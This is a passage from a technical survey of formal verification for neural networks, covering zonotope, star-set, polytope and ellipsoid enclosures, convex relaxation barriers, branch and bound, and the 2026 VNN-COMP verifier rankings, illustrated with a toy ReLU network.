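PyRAT lets its user cap the number of symbols and applies heuristics to decide which to merge. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) describes a zonotope variant for computations that repeat a step until the result settles. These computations have no fixed limit on the number of layers, and without merging, the set would gain symbols with every repetition.

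### Constrained, polynomial and hybrid zonotopes

Three extensions of zonotopes reduce the precision lost at the ReLU or other nonlinear functions, but each makes the set's bounds harder to compute.

A *constrained zonotope* adds linear inequalities on the noise symbols, which cut pieces off the cube before the verifier projects it. The cut cube need not be symmetric, and with enough inequalities its image can be any polytope. For an unstable neuron, PyRAT adds the conditions that the output is at least 0 and at least z, which trim the parallelogram to the triangle. This raises the toy network's lower bound to 0. The upper bound stays at 3 because, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, each neuron's triangle reaches up to 1.5 and no condition prevents both neurons from taking that value at once.

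Finding the limits of a plain zonotope takes one sum per neuron. For a constrained zonotope, each limit requires solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Lemesle and colleagues point out that standard solvers perform poorly as the number of constraints grows, and that their rounding errors can make a bound unsound. PyRAT instead multiplies each constraint by a non-negative weight and adds it to the objective. Any such weights give a valid bound, so PyRAT can improve the weights by gradient steps and stop at any point.

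*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) uses plain and constrained zonotopes to bound how far a network's output can move when engineers store the network with low-precision integers. On ACAS Xu networks, plain zonotopes gave usable bounds and were nearly 300 times faster on average than an earlier method based on symbolic bounds. At the two smallest input radii, constrained zonotopes cut the earlier method's running time by 65–80% and gave bounds that were 70–85% narrower. At larger radii, the earlier method's bounds were tighter. Using up to four constraints per neuron instead of two narrowed the output bounds by less than 0.6%, while the version with two was 35–46% faster.

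*Polynomial zonotopes* allow products and powers of symbols. The pair (e1, e1²), for example, traces a parabola, so these sets can follow a curved function, where an ordinary zonotope must enclose the curve in a flat-sided shape. Limits are harder to compute, however, because the verifier must bound a polynomial. On [-1, 1], the true range of e1² − e1 is [-0.25, 2], but treating the two terms as unrelated gives [-1, 2]. Polynomial zonotopes are used mainly in control loops.

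*Hybrid zonotopes* add binary symbols, which can only be −1 or 1. Each setting of these symbols selects one constrained zonotope, so k of them can describe a union of up to 2^k pieces. This lets hybrid zonotopes represent a ReLU network exactly. On the toy network, two binary symbols produce the four sign combinations and the exact range [0, 2]. Lemesle and colleagues report that a layer of d ReLU neurons adds 4d ordinary symbols, d binary symbols and 3d constraints, so the description grows linearly with the number of neurons. But to compute a bound, a solver has to search over the binary symbols and may have to try exponentially many combinations. So far the method works only on small networks.

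### Refining the input through the hidden cube

*Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) propagates plain zonotopes and uses constraints only to shrink the input region. The method relies on the fact that a zonotope is the image of a cube of symbol values under an affine map. The symbols that describe the input keep their meaning throughout the network, and each nonlinear layer only adds new ones. A condition on the output is therefore also a condition on the input symbols.

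On the toy network, one round of this is enough to prove that y is at most 2.5. A violation would need

1 + e1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4 > 2.5

The last two terms contribute at most 1, so e1 would have to exceed 0.5. Since e1 is simply x1, any violating input must have x1 > 0.5, and the verifier can discard the other three quarters of the square. On what remains, z1 and z2 both lie in [-0.5, 2]. The ReLU step now has slope 0.8 and μ = 0.2, which gives

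y = 0.4 + 1.6·x1 + 0.2·e3 + 0.2·e4

This is at most 2.4, so no violation exists. The smaller region would not improve the interval bound, which stays at 4 because each neuron can still reach 2 separately.

The final enclosure, [0.8, 2.4], covers only the inputs that the first round left unresolved. It omits 0, which the network does output on the original square, so it is not the network's output range over that square. The refinement is still valid for the claim used to guide it.

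The same symbols can also be used to find counterexamples. Take the false claim that y is at most 1.9. The formula for y is largest when e1 = e3 = e4 = 1, and e2 does not appear in it, so e2 can stay at 0. These values correspond to the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0, for which the network outputs 2, which disproves the claim. On safenlp, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, this method found 647 counterexamples within 50 iterations, compared with 257 for a standard one-step gradient attack.

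Koller and colleagues build both parts into a branch-and-bound search and compare runs with and without the refinement on eight benchmarks from the 2024 competition. The benefit varies by benchmark, as four of them show. Each cell gives the value without refinement, then with it. The averages cover only instances that both versions solved.

| Benchmark | Average subproblems | Average time | Solved |
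|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 5 inputs | 1,611 → 652 | 0.7 s → 0.8 s | 99.5% → 99.5% |
| safenlp, sentences | 4,402 → 1,529 | 1.6 s → 0.3 s | 80.8% → 89.2% |
| cora, images | 3.5 → 1 | 4.9 s → 0.1 s | 40.0% → 81.1% |
| tllverifybench, 2 inputs | 118 → 111 | 18.7 s → 36.1 s | 100% → 100% |

The refinement reduced the number of subproblems on every benchmark, but each iteration can take longer. With only a few inputs, plain splitting already works well, and the reduction may not make up for the extra time. Across all eight benchmarks, the refinement settled 168 additional instances, 155 by finding a counterexample to the claim and 13 by proving it.

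The method also depends on avoiding exact bounds for constrained zonotopes. On 45 ACAS Xu instances, exact bounds took an average of 823 seconds per instance, while a quick approximation took one second. The number of subproblems was almost the same, at 277.0 and 277.6.

### A ReLU network as two zonotopes

Maximising a linear function over a zonotope takes one formula. Jordan and colleagues prove that the problem becomes NP-hard if the function also applies a ReLU to each coordinate, because it is then equivalent to verifying a network with one hidden layer. Over a box it stays easy, since each coordinate can be treated separately. As a compromise, they group the neurons in pairs. A two-dimensional zonotope with m generators has only 2m corners, and the optimum lies at a corner, at a point where the boundary crosses an axis, or at the origin. The toy network has one pair, whose zonotope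 is a diamond with corners (±2, 0) and (0, ±2), so checking these points gives the exact maximum of 2.

Froese and others later found a more direct link between the two subjects. In a network with one hidden layer and no biases, each hidden neuron computes max(0, w·x) for some weight vector w. When x has length 1, this is how far the line segment from 0 to w extends in the direction x. For other x, that distance is multiplied by the length of x. Adding neurons corresponds to adding segments, and a sum of segments is a zonotope. The neurons with positive output weights form one zonotope, Z+, and those with negative output weights form another, Z−. The network's output at x is the extent of Z+ in that direction minus the extent of Z−, with the same scaling. The output is never positive if and only if Z+ lies inside Z−.

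These zonotopes encode weights, unlike the ones a verifier propagates, which contain neuron values. For the toy network, Z+ is the diamond with corners (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 0). The claim that y never exceeds 2·|x1| + |x2| for any input is equivalent to this diamond fitting inside the rectangle [-2, 2] × [-1, 1]. The diamond does fit, so the claim holds.

### How hard containment is

Checking whether one zonotope contains another is coNP-complete when the number of dimensions d may grow. Such a problem can still be manageable when d is small, ideally with an algorithm whose running time is some function of d, however large, times a fixed power of the input size N. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that deciding whether one zonotope is *not* inside another is W[1]-hard with respect to d,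 so no such algorithm exists under standard assumptions.

Froese and colleagues start from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose nodes have k colours contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to one another. They assign each node a number and build a network with one input per colour. Each input contributes at most one point to the output, which it does when it equals the number of a node of its colour. Each pair of inputs contributes at most one more point, when its sum equals the sum of the numbers of two connected nodes. The numbers come from a Sidon set, in which all pairwise sums differ, so a sum identifies its edge. For three colours, the output reaches 6 if the graph contains the required triangle, and otherwise never exceeds 5. A fast verifier for networks with few inputs would therefore solve the graph problem quickly. A further step removes the biases,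 and the duality then extends the result to zonotopes.

The straightforward algorithm lists every corner of the inner zonotope and uses a linear program to test whether each one lies in the outer zonotope. With n generators in d dimensions, this takes about n^(d−1) steps, each taking polynomial time. A zonotope with 100 generators has at most 200 corners in two dimensions, but it can have almost 4 trillion in ten. Froese and colleagues show that enumeration is essentially optimal under the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption that certain logic problems require exponential time. A better algorithm might lower the exponent by a constant factor, but the exponent would still grow in proportion to d.

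The same holds for network verification. For a network with h hidden layers of n neurons and d inputs, listing all the linear pieces takes about n^(h·d) steps. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so this comes to about 50^30 steps, a 51-digit number. Depth alone can make the problem hard, since deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard even for networks with a single input. These results also concern only the worst case, and verifiers solve nearly all the ACAS Xu benchmark instances within seconds.

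### When the allowed set is a zonotope

The last step of a proof by enclosure checks whether the computed set E lies inside the allowed set Y. If linear inequalities define Y, this is easy. For a condition a·y ≤ b and a zonotope with centre c and generators g1, …, gm, the verifier checks whether

a·c + |a·g1| + … + |a·gm| ≤ b

and repeats this for each inequality. If Y is itself a zonotope, described by its generators, the check becomes the containment problem. A verifier may then have a perfectly good enclosure and still be unable to tell quickly whether it proves the claim.

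With two or three outputs, the tool can list the corners or convert Y into inequalities. In higher dimensions it can use a test that is sound but incomplete. The test tries to write each generator of E, and the offset between the two centres, as a combination of Y's generators. If the absolute values of the coefficients on each generator of Y add up to at most 1, E lies inside Y. A linear program can find such coefficients when they exist, but containment can also hold without them. If there are none, the tool answers "unknown", even though the enclosure may already be tight enough.

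This situation arises when a computation repeats, since the verifier must then check whether the latest set lies inside an earlier one. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* treats fast inclusion checks as a design requirement. One way to make the check fast is to give the outer zonotope exactly d independent generators. The outer zonotope is then a slanted box with only 2d faces, and the check is as fast as for any other short list of inequalities.

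An engineer who is free to choose the allowed set Y can pick such a shape from the start. Simplifying an existing Y is riskier, because order reduction makes a set larger. This is safe for an enclosure, but an enlarged Y may include outputs that the original specification forbids.

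## Polytopes and linear relaxations

A polytope is a bounded set defined by finitely many linear inequalities. Boxes and zonotopes are polytopes, but not all polytopes are symmetric as these are. A polytope can therefore exactly match the triangle around a ReLU's graph, which a zonotope cannot. For any polytope of inputs, the tightest convex enclosure of a ReLU network's outputs, called their *convex hull*, is also a polytope.

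Polytopes can be hard to compute. A polytope can be stored as a list of inequalities or a list of corners, and converting one into the other can be infeasible. The cube of all 784-pixel images needs only 1,568 inequalities but has 2^784 corners. A verifier has to apply affine layers, which is easy with corners, and add extra conditions, which is easy with inequalities.

### Star sets

A star set avoids the conversion by putting the inequalities on separate parameters. It contains every point of the form

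c + p1·v1 + p2·v2 + … + pm·vm

where the parameters p1, …, pm satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Constrained zonotopes have almost the same structure, except that their parameters start out in a cube. An affine layer changes c and the vectors v1, …, vm and leaves the inequalities alone. To find a neuron's bounds, the verifier solves two linear programs over the parameters.

Star sets also allow an exact ReLU step. If a neuron z is unstable, the verifier makes two copies of the star. One copy gets the extra inequality z ≥ 0 and keeps z as it is, and the other gets z ≤ 0 and replaces z with zero. On the toy network, the parameters are x1 and x2. The first neuron cuts the square along one diagonal and the second cuts both halves along the other, which gives four stars, one for each triangle. The union of their outputs is exactly [0, 2].

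Because the parameters still describe the inputs, this analysis can also return the full set of counterexamples. For the false claim that y is at most 1.9, the verifier adds the constraint y > 1.9 to each star, which leaves exactly the strip and the two slivers described in the first section. Ladner and colleagues note that the verifier NNV can construct and display such sets.

The number of stars can double at every unstable neuron. Many of these stars are empty, but the number still grows exponentially in the worst case, and each nonempty star needs its own linear programs. NNV therefore tries approximate stars first, which need less computation, and moves to exact analysis only if they fail.

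### The triangle relaxation

An approximate star keeps a single set and encloses each unstable neuron in its triangle. For a neuron with input z, output a and bounds l < 0 < u, the triangle consists of three inequalities:

a ≥ 0

a ≥ z

a ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l)

With these inequalities at every unstable neuron and equations for the affine layers, the whole network becomes one linear program, whose maximum is a sound upper bound on the output. In the toy network the third inequality is a ≤ 0.5·z + 1, so

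y ≤ 0.5·z1 + 0.5·z2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

Both outputs are at least 0, so the enclosure is [0, 3], the same as with PyRAT's constrained zonotopes. The claim that y is at most 2.5 therefore remains unproved.

The triangle depends on l and u, so the verifier needs bounds for every hidden neuron before it can bound the output. Computing the tightest possible bounds takes two linear programs per neuron, and these programs grow with each layer.

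### One line above and one below

Most fast verifiers drop one of the two lower inequalities. That leaves one line above the ReLU's graph and one below it, so they don't need to solve a linear program. DeepPoly, Singh and colleagues' method from the first section, works this way, as does the closely related CROWN.

The calculation runs backwards from the output. To bound y from above, the verifier looks at the sign of each neuron's coefficient in the formula for y. It replaces neurons with positive coefficients by their upper lines and neurons with negative coefficients by their lower lines. It then substitutes the affine formula for each z, collects terms, and repeats this for the layer before, until only the network's inputs are left. If the input region is a box, the verifier finds the maximum by choosing the end of each input's interval that gives the larger value. In the toy network,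 this is the calculation above, in which x2 cancels and x1 + 2 remains. Such terms can cancel because the verifier takes no maximum until it reaches the inputs.

The upper line is the same as the triangle's. The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 and still be sound. DeepPoly uses slope 0 if |l| ≥ u and slope 1 otherwise, which gives the smaller area between the lines. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that if both lines have the same slope, the method gives the zonotope enclosure of the last section.

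Area is only a rule of thumb, because the best slope depends on the claim. On the toy network, a lower slope of λ at both neurons gives

y ≥ λ·(z1 + z2) = 2λ·x1 ≥ −2λ

Slope 0 therefore proves that y is never negative, whereas the zonotope's slope of 0.5 gives only a lower bound of −1. Slope 1 proves that y is at least 2·x1, which is also true, but slope 0 gives only y − 2·x1 ≥ −2. The triangle proves both claims because it keeps both lines. The α-CROWN method recovers some of this loss by using gradient steps to improve the slopes for each claim. Every slope it tries gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop at any step.

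### The single-neuron barrier

All the methods so far, even those that tune slopes or solve linear programs to optimality, enclose each neuron separately, using only its own z and a. The triangle is the tightest convex set of that kind. Salman and colleagues bring the existing methods into one framework and prove that none of them can give tighter bounds than the linear program with a triangle at every neuron. This limit also applies to dual methods, which optimise weights on the constraints instead of the neuron values and reach the same optimum under mild conditions.

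Nobody had computed this limit for many networks, so it was unclear whether it mattered in practice. If the full linear program were nearly exact, researchers would only need faster ways to approximate it. Salman and colleagues therefore solved it on a cluster of 1,000 machines, in experiments that took more than 22 years of processor time. The table gives some of their results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, as percentages of the MNIST test images. The attack column counts images that the network gets wrong before or after an attack. The last two columns count every image that the method failed to prove robust. The exact solver's results are ranges because it was limited to an hour per image.

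| Training, radius | Attack | Exact solver | Triangles throughout | One line each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.37 | 20.43 to 48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| Against attacks, 0.1 | 15.86 | 16.25 to 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| For the relaxation, 0.1 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |

For the network trained against attacks, the full linear program proves robustness for about ten percentage points more of the images than the fast method, but it still misses at least 27 points that the exact solver shows to be robust. This loss comes from the triangle relaxation, so a better linear-program solver cannot remove it. On the network trained for the relaxation, the gap to the exact answer is less than three points. As with intervals, training can make a loose shape sufficient, and Salman and colleagues accordingly say that the barrier need not be a problem for certified training. It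 is still a problem for anyone verifying a network that someone else trained in the ordinary way.

### Using all of a neuron's inputs

Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, got past the barrier while still relaxing one neuron at a time. Their relaxation bounds a in terms of each of the neuron's inputs, assuming these lie in a box, rather than only in terms of the sum z, as the triangle does. The lower inequalities stay the same, but a family of upper planes replaces the single upper line.

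For the first neuron of the toy network, there are two such planes:

ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ x1 + 1

ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ x2 + 1

The second holds because x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at least −1, and the first follows in the same way. The triangle's upper line, 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1, is just the average of the two, so it is never tighter than the lower of them. For the other neuron, the planes are x1 + 1 and 1 − x2. Adding one plane from each neuron gives

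y ≤ (x2 + 1) + (1 − x2) = 2

which is exact. The barrier was therefore not a consequence of treating neurons singly. It came from compressing each neuron's inputs into one number before relaxing.

The drawback is the number of planes. A neuron with d inputs can have up to ⌈d/2⌉ times as many planes as there are ways to choose ⌈d/2⌉ of the d inputs. That is 2 planes for two inputs, 1,260 for ten, and a 31-digit number for a hundred. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues avoid listing them all. Their algorithm takes a proposed solution and finds the plane that the solution violates most, in time proportional to d. If the triangle program returns x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and a = 1.5 at both neurons, the algorithm returns the two planes just added together, because each limits its neuron to 1 at that point. One round proves that y is at most 2.5.

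They built two verifiers on this idea. FastC2V starts from DeepPoly's lines and swaps in violated planes once. OptC2V adds planes to the triangle program over three rounds. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method proved robust and the average time per image. The MNIST networks are fully connected, with the depth and width shown, and were not trained against attacks. kPoly, a multi-neuron method by Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, was timed on a different computer.

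| Method | MNIST, 6 × 100 | MNIST, 9 × 200 | CIFAR-10, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7 s) | 259 (5.6 s) | 359 (2.8 s) |
| FastC2V | 279 (8.7 s) | 392 (57 s) | 390 (15 s) |
| Triangle program | 201 (51 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 373 (38 s) |
| OptC2V | 429 (137 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 398 (105 s) |
| kPoly | 441 | 506 | 399 |
| Withstood attacks | 842 | 911 | 482 |

FastC2V proves more images robust than the full triangle program on all three networks, and takes less time. Choosing one plane well can therefore help more than solving optimally with poorly chosen planes. On a larger MNIST network trained for provable robustness, the triangle program proved more images, 743 compared with 691 for FastC2V. On the ordinary networks, even OptC2V and kPoly leave about 40 to 50% of the attack-resistant images unproved.

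### Relaxing neurons together

kPoly takes several neurons of a layer and encloses their joint behaviour. On the toy network, the joint convex hull of both neurons also gives the exact range. The pairs (z1, z2) fill the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, and at every point of it the two outputs add up to at most 2. Since that is a linear inequality, it also holds throughout the convex hull.

The improvement depends on the diamond constraint. If the verifier used only the fact that z1 and z2 each lie in [-2, 2], the joint hull would be the product of the two triangles, and the bound would stay at 3. Grouping neurons therefore helps only if the verifier also tracks how their inputs depend on one another.

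Mao and colleagues give a small case in which grouping only the unstable neurons fails for a similar reason. The larger of two numbers in [0, 1] can be written as

max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2)

The network has only one unstable neuron, so a method like kPoly's has no other unstable neuron to group it with and uses the triangle relaxation, which gives an upper bound of 1.5. A relaxation that also includes the stable neuron carrying x2 can use the inequality ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, which lowers the bound to 1, the exact value. Repeating this argument extends the result to the maximum of any number of inputs. Mao and colleagues count this as a multi-neuron relaxation, although Tjandraatmadja and colleagues call the same kind of inequality single-neuron.

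### A barrier for every convex relaxation

Mao and colleagues prove that increasing the number of neurons in each group cannot give exact bounds for every network, even if the relaxation computes the exact convex hull of every layer. They also formalised their proofs in the proof checker Lean.

Their example has two inputs in [-1, 1] and two first-layer neurons:

u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5)

u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5)

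The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, using two ReLU neurons for each absolute value.

When u1 and u2 are both positive, their sum is −2·x1 − 1, which is at most 1, so the reachable pairs fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). When only one of them is positive, it can reach 2, which adds two line segments along the axes, ending at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The output is the L1 distance from (u1, u2) to (1, 1), and its true minimum over the reachable pairs is 1.

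The convex hull of this shape is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). It contains the point (1, 1), halfway between the tips of the spikes, where the output is 0, so the verifier's lower bound drops from 1 to 0. Analyzing the later layers exactly does not help, because nothing in them excludes (1, 1). Multiplying the output by 1,000 raises the error from 1 to 1,000, so no fixed error allowance covers every case.

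A relaxation that spans both parts of the network would exclude the unreachable point (1, 1). Mao and colleagues make such a relaxation inexact by inserting layers between the two parts that pass their values on unchanged. The network still computes the same function, but it is now too deep for the relaxation to span both parts. This works against any relaxation that spans a fixed number of layers, and even against one that always spans 99% of them. Only a relaxation of the entire network at once is exact in every case, and computing that is as hard as the original problem. Mao and colleagues extend the result to other common neuron functions, including the sigmoid.

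The theorem shows what can happen, using networks built for the proof. It does not establish how large the error is on trained networks. Measurements like those in the two tables above are more informative about that.

### Changing the network or the region

One of two ways around this barrier is to rewrite the network. Mao and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent on the input region for which layer-by-layer convex hulls give exact bounds. Their construction clips the output at its true minimum and maximum, so building it requires already knowing those bounds, and they acknowledge that it is not practical. On a single fixed region, the same clipping makes even intervals exact, as it did for the toy network, so the theorem is weak evidence for multi-neuron relaxations in particular. The example with the maximum of two inputs is more persuasive because that network can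 be written down without knowing the bounds.

Rewriting a network can also make it harder to verify. The competition benchmark Relusplitter replaces existing networks with equivalent ones in which stable neurons have become unstable.

The other way is to divide the input region. Layer-by-layer hulls are exact if every piece of the region is a convex polytope and remains one after each layer. In the example with the spikes, splitting by the signs of the two first-layer neurons is enough. One piece then maps to the small triangle, two map to segments along the axes, and one maps to the point (0, 0). None of their hulls contains (1, 1), and the smallest of the four lower bounds is 1.

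Mao and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, exact hulls never need more pieces than a single-neuron relaxation. They assume that the single-neuron method keeps splitting until every neuron is stable. Under that rule, the toy network needs four pieces with triangles and one with exact hulls. In another of their examples, exact hulls need exponentially fewer pieces than DeepPoly. However, these counts don't include the work per piece, and computing the exact hull for a wide layer takes far too much computation.

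### Branch and bound

Complete verifiers automate this division with branch and bound. The verifier first computes a quick bound for the whole problem. If the bound does not prove the claim, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and creates two subproblems, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0. It then bounds each subproblem and discards any for which the bound proves the claim. It splits the rest again, and continues until no subproblems are left or it finds a counterexample.

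On the toy network with CROWN-type lines, the bound starts at 3. Splitting on z1 gives these results:

| Subproblem | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 0 | 0.5·z2 + 1 ≤ 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 | z1 + 0.5·z2 + 1 ≤ 3 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 ≤ 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 ≤ 2 |

One split leaves the overall bound at 3, because the half with z1 ≥ 0 still contains an unstable neuron. Splitting that half on z2 lowers the bound to 2. The proof that y is at most 2.5 needs three final subproblems, one fewer than exact star analysis needs, because splitting can stop once the bound is low enough.

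A plain backward pass does not use the condition that defines a subproblem, which can loosen the bound. When both neurons are active, y equals 2·x1, which can be as low as −2 over the whole square. The conditions z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 imply that x1 is not negative, so the true minimum is 0. β-CROWN uses such conditions much as PyRAT uses its constraints, by subtracting a non-negative multiple of each from the quantity it minimises. Here, multiples of 1 give y − z1 − z2 = 0, which is the exact bound.

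For ReLU networks this procedure is complete, because the network is affine once every neuron has a fixed sign. For curved functions such as the sigmoid, splitting narrows the gap but never fully closes it. In the worst case, n unstable neurons lead to 2^n subproblems. A tighter relaxation allows the search to stop earlier, while one that is faster to compute allows it to examine more subproblems per second. In practice the faster relaxations have done very well, largely because a graphics processor can bound thousands of subproblems at the same time.

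Mao and colleagues suggest that multi-neuron relaxations could further reduce the number of subproblems. Their statement that all existing branch-and-bound methods use single-neuron relaxations is a little too strong, because the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, already adds cutting planes, extra inequalities that can link several neurons, to its line bounds.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is the broadest current comparison of complete tools. In 2026, its main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and its extended track had six more benchmarks. The organisers add up each tool's points on a benchmark and scale the totals so that the best tool gets 100. A benchmark with 12 instances therefore counts as much as one with 1,080. The table lists the top nine tools and nnenum, which came eleventh, along with the kinds of set their developers describe.

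| Place | Tool | Sets or bounds | Score | Instances settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | lines with adjustable slopes, cutting planes | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | adjustable lines, zonotopes, star sets | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | several kinds of zonotope | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | abstraction and linear programs, guided by a logic solver | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
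| 5 | NNV | star sets | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| 6 | CORA | zonotopes | 1,055.5 | 1,776 |
| 7 | Bright | lines above and below | 1,000.5 | 2,048 |
| 8 | n2v | star sets, zonotopes, boxes | 984.5 | 1,677 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | adjustable lines without splitting | 665.3 | 1,551 |
| 11 | nnenum | star sets, with cheaper sets first | 489.3 | 1,378 |

The networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The next table uses six benchmarks to compare the highest-ranked tools that rely mainly on lines, zonotopes and star sets. The last three columns show how many instances each tool settled, by proof or counterexample.

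| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU, drone control | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 9 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 177 |
| ViT, small image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 70 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 119 | 105 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 | 110 | 90 |
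| VGGNet16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 18 | 15 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every instance on the largest network, but fewer than two thirds of the instances on transformers a thousandth of its size. Some input regions for the largest network allow only a single pixel to change. On LSNC-ReLU, the smallest network in the table, α,β-CROWN settled all 80 instances, while PyRAT and NNV found a few counterexamples but no proofs.

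### What the rankings measure

The results do not support ranking lines above zonotopes and zonotopes above star sets, because the tools differ in too many other ways.

Splitting alone can account for very large differences. SuperSimple uses the same family of bounds and the same software library as α,β-CROWN, but never splits. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 139. On a malware benchmark, where the bounds are tight enough without splitting, SuperSimple proved 120 and α,β-CROWN proved 121. Even this comparison is imperfect, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. Every team could choose between machines of equal cost. The first eight tools all ran on one with a graphics processor, while nnenum ran on one without. NNV also ran on a machine with a graphics processor but, according to its developers, does its star-set analysis on the CPU.

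Engineering also matters. One group at Stony Brook University entered two tools that use star sets, Vibecheck and nnenum, and they finished nine places apart. The group built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, combining most of the known techniques.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the scores. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24, including four of the six in the last table. To make the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks harder, it removed the images that plain CROWN can prove, which is one reason SuperSimple has no proofs on either. The scaling also makes each score depend on the other entrants. On the transformers, the tool ACT returned "holds" for all 200 instances and no counterexample contradicted it, so α,β-CROWN received only 61.5 points for its 123 proofs.

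*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the previous year's results, which support the same point. That competition had seven ranked tools and 16 main benchmarks, so the fairest comparison is by share of the maximum score.

| Tool | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| NeuralSAT | 89.4% | 71.9% |
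| PyRAT | 76.8% | 75.6% |
| CORA | 61.7% | 44.0% |
| NNV | 49.8% | 47.9% |
| nnenum | 46.3% | 20.4% |

In 2026 the main track gained seven benchmarks from the previous year's extended track and one new one, and the organisers checked counterexamples more strictly. NeuralSAT fell from second place to fourth, although both reports list the same version of its code. If that listing is correct, the fall is due entirely to the new benchmarks, rules and competitors. PyRAT kept its zonotopes but moved to a machine with a GPU, and its share hardly changed. Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 results with and without a tolerance of one millionth for rounding errors, and NNV and nnenum swapped places between the two rankings.

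Measuring the effect of shape requires changing the relaxation while keeping the rest of the verifier the same. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues came close to this when they ran their own implementations of DeepPoly and FastC2V on one machine. On the six-layer MNIST network, FastC2V's tighter relaxation raised the number of images verified from 160 to 279, but took about twelve times as long per image. Neither method used branch and bound, so the experiment does not show whether DeepPoly with branch and bound would have verified more images than FastC2V in the same time.

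## Ellipsoids and norm balls

Boxes, zonotopes and general polytopes all have flat sides. An ellipsoid is curved. It contains every point x for which

(x − c)ᵀ · P⁻¹ · (x − c) ≤ 1

where c is the centre and the symmetric matrix P sets the lengths and directions of the axes. If P is ρ² times the identity matrix, the ellipsoid is a round ball of radius ρ.

A norm ball contains all points within a given distance of its centre, so its shape depends on the norm used to measure distance. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and its ball is round. The l∞ norm is the largest change in any one coordinate, and its ball is a cube. The l1 norm adds up the changes in all coordinates, and its ball in the plane is a diamond.

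An ellipsoid for a 500-neuron layer takes 125,750 numbers to describe, far more than a box. Unlike a zonotope's description, an ellipsoid's does not grow with network depth.

### What keeps an ellipsoid an ellipsoid

An affine layer with weights W and bias b maps an ellipsoid with centre c and matrix P exactly to another ellipsoid, with centre W·c + b and matrix W·P·Wᵀ. In the toy network, the smallest ball around the input square has radius √2, and the first layer maps it to a disc of radius 2 in the plane of z1 and z2. The disc's area is about 12.6, compared with 8 for the diamond that the square actually maps to and 16 for the box around that diamond.

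Most other operations do not produce ellipsoids. Two overlapping discs intersect in a lens. Adding every point of a wide ellipse to every point of a tall one gives a rounded shape that is not an ellipse. The ReLU turns the disc of radius 2 into a quarter disc. A verifier that works layer by layer must enclose each of these results in a new ellipsoid, which adds surplus points. A layer with more neurons than the one before also causes difficulty, because the ellipsoid is then flat in some directions and P has no inverse.

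### Two balls for one square

The toy network's input region is a square, so a method that accepts only balls has to replace the square with one. On a ball of radius r around the origin, the network's largest output is exactly 2r, at x1 = r, x2 = 0.

The smallest ball that contains the square therefore gives an upper bound of 2.83, which is sound for the square but too loose to prove that y is at most 2.5. The largest ball inside the square has radius 1 and gives 2, the exact maximum, but it leaves out the corners, which make up 21% of the square. The result is exact only because this network reaches its maximum over the square at a point in the ball. For z1 = x1 + x2, the same ball gives a maximum of 1.41, but the true maximum over the square is 2, at a corner.

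Replacing a cube with the largest ball inside it or the smallest ball around it becomes less accurate in higher dimensions. In ten dimensions, the inner ball fills 0.25% of the cube, and the outer ball has about 250 times the cube's volume.

### Quadratic constraints

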